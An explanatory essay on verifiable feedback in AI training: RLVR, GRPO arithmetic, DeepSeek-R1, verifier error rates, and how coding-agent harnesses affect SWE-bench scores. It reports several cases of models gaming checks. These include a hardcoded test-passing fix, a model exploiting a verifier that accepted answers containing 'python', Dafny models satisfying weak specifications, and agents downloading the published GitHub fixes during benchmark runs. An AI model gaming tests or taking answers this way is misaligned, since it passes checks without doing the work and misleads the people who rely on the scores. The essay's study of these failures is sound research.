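# Verifiable feedback in coding and mathematics, and what robots would need to learn the same way

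## What a verifiable feedback loop is and what the claim about it says

In a verifiable feedback loop, an AI system attempts a task, an automatic check determines whether it succeeded, and the result shapes what happens next. Software and mathematics come with such checks nearly ready-made. A computer can run a program against its tests in seconds, and it can check a proof line by line if the proof is written in a suitable language. AI systems have advanced fastest in coding and mathematics, and a number of researchers attribute this to the checks. In robotics, by contrast, no ready-made test detects that a robot has dropped a cup, and someone has to pick the cup up before the robot can try again.

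### Weights, training and the software around a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. They change while developers train the model and stay the same while people use it. Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model works through a huge body of existing text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit this stage with the model's knowledge of the world and its command of language. Nobody checks whether the model's output is correct during pretraining, so the model learns to continue text the way people wrote it, including their mistakes.

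*Reinforcement learning* instead trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces an answer, a *verifier* gives it a number called the *reward* (often 1 for success and 0 for failure), and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For chatbots, the reward has usually come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program supplies the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, recommends using a program wherever one exists, because it scores the same answer the same way every time, immediately and at almost no cost. Developers still use learned rewards for helpfulness because no program can decide whether a reply was helpful.

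Verifiers check work in different ways. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes some that compare a final answer with an answer key and others that run the work itself. For example, a verifier can execute a program against its tests or check a proof in Lean, a programming language built for that purpose. Language models can also serve as verifiers by judging an answer against a reference.

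The remaining part is the *harness*, the software around the model while it works. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) include in the harness everything that assembles the model's input, gives it functions to call, runs its programs and records what happened. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives a small example of its effect. Three years ago, a chatbot asked for the seventh digit of 23/145 would more or less guess, with a one in ten chance of being right. Today it passes the division to a program that can do arithmetic and gets the correct digit, 6. The model itself doesn't have to be better at arithmetic for this to work. A *coding agent* is a language model whose harness lets it read, write and run code over many steps.

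### One loop, step by step

A unit test is a short program that calls a piece of code with a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Suppose a function that is meant to identify leap years checks only whether the year is divisible by four. A unit test that calls it with 1900 fails, because the function returns yes and the right answer is no.

The starting state is these files with their failing test. In its attempt, a coding agent reads the failure message, finds the function and adds an exception for years divisible by 100. The agent runs the tests again, and the verdict is mixed. The test for 1900 now passes, but the test for 2000, which used to pass, fails because century years divisible by 400 are leap years. The agent revises the function again, and all the tests pass. Version control, which stores earlier states of the files, can then restore the original broken function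 so that another attempt, or a thousand attempts at once, can begin from exactly the same state.

Karpathy's November 2025 post *Verifiability* lists three requirements for an environment: it has to be resettable, efficient enough to allow many attempts, and rewardable by an automated process. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* focuses on the check itself. People should agree on what a good solution is, each check should take seconds, many checks should run in parallel, the results should closely track real quality, and it should be possible to rank solutions by how good they are. The leap-year test lacks the last property because it can only pass or fail, though Wei notes that averaging over many pass-or-fail examples produces a graded score.

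Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand. Somebody had to know about 1900 and 2000 to write the tests, for example. In software, people have often already done this work, since code usually comes with tests, as Li and colleagues point out. For a physical task, somebody must first build a way to check the result.

If the suite had tested only 1900, the agent could have stopped after its first repair, because every test would have passed even with the program broken for 2000. It could also have added a line that returns "no" for 1900 and left the faulty rule alone. The second is *reward hacking*, which means passing the verifier's check without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Both are possible because a test suite covers only a fraction of the inputs a program may receive. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) proposes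 to remove this weakness with formal verification, which certifies a program for every input. Someone must then state exactly what the program has to guarantee and supply intermediate assertions that help the checking software complete the proof. Gupta and Joshi describe a limitation that remains in Lean even if the proof checker is perfect. The checker certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may fail to capture the problem its author had in mind.

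### Where the verdict goes

The same failing test can help in training, during a task or in a search, and what it changes is different each time.

In training, feedback changes the model's weights. Suppose the leap-year repair is one of many thousands of exercises. The model attempts it eight times, and the verifier scores each attempt. A common training method compares each score with the average of the eight and makes the better attempts more probable. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Otherwise, even after the tests are removed, the model is slightly more likely to handle century years correctly and, its developers hope, more careful about exceptions in general.

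During a task the model's weights stay fixed, and the failure message is more text for it to take into account. *Agents are Robots Too* (Hu, 2025), a talk by an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, compares this to steering. A controller has to measure how far the car turned and correct, because the position of the wheel alone does not give that information. A coding agent cannot correct in this way if it starts a long-running command and cannot see its output or stop it. When the session ends, the model retains nothing new about century years unless the harness has saved a note.

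Search needs no learning. The harness requests fifty versions of the function, runs the tests on each and keeps those that pass. More elaborate searches develop the best candidates further. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a growing share of all computing power now goes into answering the question rather than into prior training.

A company can combine these methods in one product by training a model against tests, letting it read test results while it works, and running it fifty times on a hard problem. You cannot tell from a high success rate alone which use of the tests produced it.

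### The arithmetic of checked sampling

Suppose a search makes *k* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right one time in twenty (*p* = 0.05) will produce at least one right answer in 50 attempts about 92% of the time.

A correct answer is useful only if the verifier can identify it. Suppose a fraction *p* of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts all of them along with a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. Wrong answers that are accepted then make up (1 − *p*)*f* of all attempts, so the correct share of the accepted answers is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

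| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 50 attempts | Correct share of accepted answers if *f* = 0.02 | Correct share if *f* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | over 99.9% | 93% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 72% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 34% | 9% |

The second formula does not depend on the number of attempts. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it does not raise the share of accepted answers that are right. With the same checker, that share falls as problems get harder, because more of the sampled answers are wrong.

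Real verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct (*p* = 0.05), the rule-based checker reduces the chance of finding an accepted correct answer in 50 attempts only from 92% to 90%, and every answer it accepts is correct. With the language model, only about 12% of accepted answers would be correct.

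The first formula is optimistic because it assumes that attempts at a problem are independent. A model that always solves 5% of the problems in a set and never solves the rest also has an average success rate of 0.05, but it solves no more of them with fifty attempts per problem than with one. Actual models fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

*f* changes during training, because the model shifts towards whatever the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, with a verifier rigged to accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this and ended up with 0.6% of its answers correct, against 85.6% with a sound verifier. A model can't learn to trigger random errors in the same way, and these did far less damage in another study that Gupta and Joshi cover. A model trained with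 the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without the noise.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that feedback loops, and not the weights alone, drove progress in coding and mathematics may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim may mean that feedback improves what a model can do without changing its weights. To test this, an experimenter keeps the model the same and changes the harness, for instance by withholding the test results or allowing only one attempt. A fair comparison also keeps the amount of computing equal, because fifty attempts use roughly fifty times as much as one, and some of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than the feedback.

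Or they may mean that training against verifiers produced much of the ability now in the weights. Testing this version would require comparing a pretrained model before RLVR with the same model after it, on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularised the method, allows something close to this comparison. A model that solves a hard problem without tools would be evidence against the claim that live feedback is indispensable, but not against this version, because the model's skill may have come from the many verdicts it received during training.

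The strongest version of the claim is that coding and mathematics advanced first because they are verifiable. Wei states it as a law that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he says digital progress has so far been faster than physical progress because iteration is faster. Karpathy uses the same idea to explain why language models are strong in mathematics and code and weaker in creative and strategic work. Wei's main evidence is that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wei himself notes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the tasks that could have contradicted the law are mostly missing from it.

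### The rival explanation: written data

Another explanation for AI's early progress in coding and mathematics is that there was so much text to learn from. Programmers have published an immense amount of code, much of it with explanations, and mathematicians have published textbooks, papers and worked solutions. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, attributes AI's recent advance largely to the supply of training data, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that language models' training datasets have doubled in size about every six months since the early 2010s. The largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens.

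*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens after removing either the code or the mathematics. Earlier studies had found that code helps reasoning generally. In this experiment, with the total amount of training held fixed, tokens spent on code came at the expense of mathematical reasoning, and vice versa. What a model reads therefore alters its ability in coding and mathematics before any verifier is involved, but the amount of written data alone doesn't explain the effect.

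The order of events is consistent with both explanations. According to Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, language models grew from 2019 to 2023 by imitating ever more web text, and developers later added reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments. The arithmetic above suggests how the two fit together. Pretraining gives a model its initial *p*, and feedback can multiply a small *p* but cannot raise it from zero. The dispute is therefore about how much each contributes. The most informative cases are fields with plenty of text but no easy way to check answers. Karpathy's observation that creative work lags supports the verifiability explanation there, although it is an informal judgement, not a measurement.

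Robotics in the summer of 2026 could not settle whether quick verifiable feedback or abundant data explains progress. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, stated in August 2026 that robotics lacks both. Roboticists have made the two points separately. Goldberg (2025) refers to the shortage of data in the title of *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, while Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *ENPIRE* that the missing piece is a repeatable loop of resetting, trying, checking and refining. If both are missing, either explanation would predict slow progress. Supplying robots with only one of them would be a better test.

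The field has also advanced since Hooker wrote. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best robot-control system's odds of beating π0, an older robot model. Those odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to late November 2026, after growing 2.4-fold in the preceding year. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robot control. These models are trained both on huge amounts of text and on digital tasks with checkable results, so supporters of either explanation can cite their lead as evidence.

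## DeepSeek-R1: training a model on answers a program can check

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics, and described its training method. Other developers soon adopted the method, and by May 2026 it was being used for tasks as ordinary as judging whether an advert fits a shopper's search on the Chinese retail site JD (*AGPO*, 2026). R1-Zero, an experimental model from the same project, is more useful than R1 for understanding what verifiers contribute. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to a pretrained model and compared its scores before and after.

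### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had written, so the base model may have learned from other AI systems' worked reasoning before any verifier was used in training.

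For the reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected problems with answers a program could check. There were 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof in ordinary language is right.

The model was instructed to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each between its own pair of markers, but was given no advice on how to reason. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, neither of which depended on the quality of the reasoning. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the answer key or, for coding contest problems, compiled the code and ran it on test cases. For format, it checked that the reasoning and the answer were in the right places.

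DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for these problems because, in its experience, models learn to exploit one during long training. It saw this later in its work on R1, when it trained the model to score higher on a learned reward model for helpfulness. The scores kept rising, but performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards like this one only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training.

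### One update, worked through

The training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO ("policy" here means the model in training). It scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. An attempt with reward *r* gets an *advantage* of

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and two attempts are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training shifts the weights to make the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable and those of the six wrong attempts less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if the model made a mistake in a correct attempt and then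 corrected it, the mistake gets as much credit as the correction.

Correct attempts count for more when they are rare. A correct attempt has an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but +0.38 if seven are correct. When all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

Two further terms keep the updates from going too far. One limits how much the training procedure can gain by making an attempt more or less probable than it was when the model produced it. The other penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the current version every 400 steps. PPO, an older method, needs a second large model to predict the eventual reward from a half-finished answer. That prediction is especially hard when the model being trained may later retract what it has written. GRPO avoids it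 by comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average.

R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The base model had to be good enough for some attempts to succeed, because a group of 16 attempts that all fail contributes nothing to training. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in only 3% of groups, compared with 85% if it solves the problem 1% of the time.

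### What the training achieved

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem, which requires no verifier, raised this to 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in the MATH problem set, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Guo and colleagues estimate that this training cost $202,000 in rented computing, excluding the pretraining of the base model.

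The answers also became much longer. By the end of training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues describe this as reflection that emerged without anyone teaching it. Word counts are weak evidence about what happens inside a model, though. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, calls it premature to draw conclusions about the model's inner workings.

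R1-Zero was awkward to use, partly because it mixed Chinese and English within an answer. To make R1, DeepSeek added readable worked examples, a second round of reinforcement learning and about 800,000 further training examples. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, so the extra stages barely improved performance on this kind of mathematics.

Later systems extended the method to proofs, which DeepSeek had left out. If a model writes its proof in Lean, the proof checker can supply the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis, traces such systems from DeepSeek-Prover through Goedel-Prover to Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems. These systems also search through many candidate proofs, so the score reflects both search and training.

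### Did the training create ability or sharpen it?

R1-Zero clearly became more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using those it already has. They usually investigate this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring the share of problems the model can solve at all.

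Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the RLVR-trained models solved more problems. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them. The table shows how one 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed during training on competition mathematics.

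| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In a similar pair of models, the one without RLVR training solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. The RLVR-trained model solved 19, all of which the other model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

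Lucky guesses could have distorted the AIME result. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem, and because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. They therefore filtered out problems that the model could sometimes get right without reasoning, and read the correct solutions to the hardest of the rest. The untrained model had solved seven of those. One case was ambiguous, and in five of the other six at least one solution was sound. Guessing is a much smaller worry in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model had solved 19 of those.

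Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small model trains on worked solutions from a stronger one. In their experiments, distillation increased the number of problems the model could solve, whereas training on a checker's verdicts made it more reliable. This fits the view that much of these models' ability comes from written data.

However, their own training run used only about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's, and a model with roughly a hundredth of the weights. They left open whether much longer training would change the result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that other researchers think it would. They argue that with unfamiliar kinds of task and enough time, reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model did not have. The survey concludes that training improves a model on problems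 it can already solve and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its competence.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give a reason why the total can hide such gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of approaches the model tries. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In Yue and colleagues' results, too, most of the improvement in pass@1 after step 150 was on the training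 problems, and little of it carried over to new ones.

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, but the simplified objective Chen and colleagues used scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, so failures alone can make the model less likely to repeat answers it has tried.

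Two other papers from mid-2026 also study very hard problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, because training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a correct one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) examines problems where every attempt fails, which leaves ordinary RLVR with nothing to reinforce, and argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can teach a model to solve them.

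Sharpening the skills a model already has may partly amount to creating new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long argument is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a problem has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole chain about once in 70,000 attempts, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts. It can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

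The newest study, from November 2026, favours sharpening but is narrow. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-weight model through 13 stages of training on school arithmetic. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also planted mistakes in the model's working and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, so training had not given the model a clearer internal signal of error. The same technique did detect a large change at the point where the model states its final answer. The rise in pass@256 is weak evidence either way, because it amounts to three problems out of 128. The first stage they examined came after 200 steps of RLVR, so the study misses any earlier change.

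Most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy therefore seems to come from making solutions the base model could already reach more likely, although the claim that RLVR never makes new problems solvable looks too strong. This sharpening is valuable when no verifier is available to pick the correct answer out of 256 attempts, because a model that is right on the first attempt can then solve problems that its base model cannot.

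### When the rewards are wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found correct answers in data that an earlier experiment had treated as entirely wrong. In that experiment, by Shao and colleagues, a model trained only on the supposedly wrong answer keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. It was one of several studies suggesting that RLVR hardly needs correct rewards. If that were right, the verifier's information could not be driving the improvement. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right, either because the problem had more than one valid answer or because the checking software had failed to match an equivalent form. They then checked the data more fully with GPT-5 Pro, an automatic equivalence checker and human inspection, and removed 16.4% of it, which left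 12,769 problems whose answers were wrong.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several versions of the data. When every answer key was wrong, accuracy was 9.0% lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME and 8.5% lower on AMC, another competition. When the keys were random numbers, accuracy was 6.7 to 27.8% lower than before training. When half the keys were wrong, five proposed improvements to GRPO did no better than GRPO.

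The model trained with wrong answer keys did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Base models often produce badly formatted or rambling answers, so part of the gain in first-attempt accuracy in any RLVR experiment may come from learning to present answers properly. Poor presentation may also have lowered R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6%, though better formatting alone is unlikely to explain the rise to 77.9%.

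Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes in training data. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and matching database queries, and found errors in 372. Models trained on the original examples scored 5 to 12% lower than models trained on the corrected ones. On the mathematics problems, correct answer keys raised pass@*k* above the base model's and wrong keys lowered it for every *k* above 1, which is further evidence that accurate feedback can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

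A mathematical model of training gives a more forgiving picture of errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier by *J*, the share of correct attempts it accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. A perfect verifier has *J* = 1 and a coin toss has *J* = 0. If *w* is the model's chance of answering a given problem wrongly, they show that under GRPO it changes at the rate

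d*w*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where η is a learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *J* can change the sign. When *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors in the verifier affect only how long this takes. When *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-weight model learning to write Python and saw the switch from improvement to decline at *J* = 0, as the equation predicts. The equation also says that nothing happens at *w* = 1, because a model that never produces a correct answer has none to reinforce.

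By this measure, even the unreliable language-model judge that Gupta and Joshi describe, with a *J* of about 0.5, would be good enough to train against. The two papers' results are easier to reconcile when *J* is calculated for each problem separately. If a verifier makes random mistakes, *J* stays positive on every problem. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct attempt and accepts wrong attempts that match the key, so *J* is negative for that problem and repeating it doesn't average out the error.

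*J* can also fall during training, as it did in the "python" experiment. Rad and colleagues allow for this, but then their equation gives only the direction of learning at a given moment and no longer guarantees where learning ends.

### Does code's feedback favour a different kind of learning?

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, agrees that feedback explains why AI advanced in coding, but credits mostly supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce existing examples. Code has strict syntax, its errors often point to a particular line, and its parts keep their meaning when programmers reuse them. A model trained on existing programs therefore gets useful information at every token. A test result, by contrast, is a single bit that doesn't show where or why the program failed. Zhao accepts that reinforcement learning has produced strong results in code and mathematics, but attributes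 them to a pretrained model and to structured verification, which is unavailable in most fields.

Zhao also ranks tasks by the quality of their feedback, from none, through shifting, noisy and indirect feedback, to immediate and certain verification. Type checking and formal proof are at the top. Running tests is one level lower because tests can expose errors but can't prove that a program is correct.

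Theory supports the claim about single bits. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) shows that a learner with no information about which answers are likely may need 2ᵏ − 1 checks to find an answer *k* bits long. That is 1,023 checks for 10 bits and more than 10³⁰ for 100 bits, which is less than a line of code. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or one for every 2.8 million tokens of pretraining. So few bits could make such a difference only because pretraining had already made good answers fairly likely.

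The explanation based on code's density is less convincing. No compiler runs during pretraining, and a model is corrected on every token it predicts, whether the text is a novel or a program. Code may well contain more reusable patterns, but that makes it good data, which brings Zhao's argument close to the rival explanation based on written text. The density explanation also fits mathematics poorly. No syntax checker can point to the faulty line in reasoning written in ordinary language, and R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold even though its reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

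DeepSeek's coding results also suggest that the speed of the check matters, separately from the nature of code. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base as R1, scored 36.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style problems, and R1 scored 65.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, the scores were closer, at 42.0% and 49.2%. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software repairs because evaluating them took so long. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking speed, because R1 also went through other kinds of training, but both sets of tasks have the properties that Zhao says make code learnable.

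A stronger test is a language with an excellent verifier and little written material. Dafny, a programming language in which software checks a proof that the program meets its specification, comes close. Tan trained open models on Dafny tasks with GRPO, and the verified score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of that gain was reward hacking, in which the models satisfied weak specifications without writing the intended program. After Tan removed the flawed tasks, a new run raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Training on a verifier's verdicts can therefore build skill where examples are scarce, although these models already knew other programming languages. The outcome was not predictable even though verification was certain, contrary to what Zhao's ranking implies, because the verifier could establish only that a program met its specification. In the second run, the models also saw the verifier's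 error messages and could revise their programs before the final score. Reinforcement learning can therefore use the detailed, local feedback that Zhao credits to supervised learning, if the verifier reports where an attempt went wrong.

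## Coding agents: tests and tools around a fixed model

Researchers measure how much feedback helps a coding agent while it works by running the same model in different harnesses, or with and without tests, and comparing the scores. Most of these comparisons use SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports, or *issues*, from open-source projects on GitHub. The agent gets the project's files as they were before the fix and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to those files. A grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that people have screened, and SWE-Bench Pro is a successor with longer tasks.

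### One issue from start to finish

Vuls is an open-source program that looks for known security flaws in the software on a computer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) examines one SWE-Bench Pro task, which is to make vuls list the applications on a Mac. Each application is a folder whose name ends in ".app". If vuls cannot read an application's proper name, it should use the folder's name without that ending, so Sample.app would then appear as "Sample".

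An agent could start by searching the project for the code that lists software on other operating systems and reading those files. It then writes a short test with an unreadable application in Sample.app and runs it to confirm that the test fails while the feature is missing. If the task were a bug report, this step would reproduce the bug. The agent edits the code and runs the test again. The test still fails, and the message shows that the program returned "Sample.app" where the test expected "Sample". The code has evidently found the right folder, so the agent adds a line to remove the ".app" ending. It runs the new test together with the project's existing ones and submits its patch. The grader applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the hidden tests there.

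In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,745 records of agents working on SWE-bench and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task, ranging from 2 to 19 depending on the agent and model. Some test runs give the agent no new information about its patch. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that fail repeatedly because they lack information about how a project runs its tests, and others that repeat the same tests without having changed the code.

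### What each part of the harness does

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* whose parts they could switch off one at a time. The harness runs in a loop. On each turn, it sends the model the task and the history, the model requests a tool, and the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the history. The tools list, search, read and edit files, and run commands in *bash*, a standard command-line language. If a command fails, the harness returns the error to the model as text and continues the run. After each edit to a Python file, a quick checker reports syntax errors and undefined names, so the model can fix them before using a turn to run the tests. The harness also blocks edits to files the model has not read, and it ends a run if the model keeps repeating the same failing request.

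The history eventually outgrows the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. With a window of 32,000 tokens, 79% of SWE-bench runs overflowed and ended when the harness did not shorten the history. Cutting or summarising old tool results raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 percentage points. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the same measures added only 2.7 points. Lewis (2026) found a similar effect in *Same Model, Different Harness* with a window of about 20,000 tokens. Shortening old results and intervening when the agent stalled raised the number of solved issues from 43 to 72 out of 169. A harness can therefore make a large difference just by keeping a run going long enough for the agent to edit and test something.

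Other parts help weak models and do little for strong ones. The smallest model Fan and colleagues tested, with 30 billion weights, solved 25.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues with a tool for keeping a written plan and 13.6% without it. A 550-billion-weight model from the same family did slightly better without the tool. When Fan and colleagues removed the special file tools and left only bash, the small model's score fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, while the large model's rose from 65.8% to 69.4% at less than half the cost.

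### Same model, different harness

A model's published scores can differ by about 10 percentage points between harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with only bash, and 63.2% in a fuller one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's product. These gaps exceed the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as progress between models.

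Single runs are noisy, however. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an earlier experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 of the hardest issues in SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome on a median of 13% of issues, the same as repeating the run with nothing changed. Swapping the model changed the outcome on 26%. On a larger set of 445 issues, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points when averaged over four models.

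Some pairings of harness and model did produce real differences. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it does not continue a reply that hits the length limit. With another model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard issues. Internet access can also distort a comparison. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access. An older comparison between a harness with web access and one without it may partly reflect such downloads.

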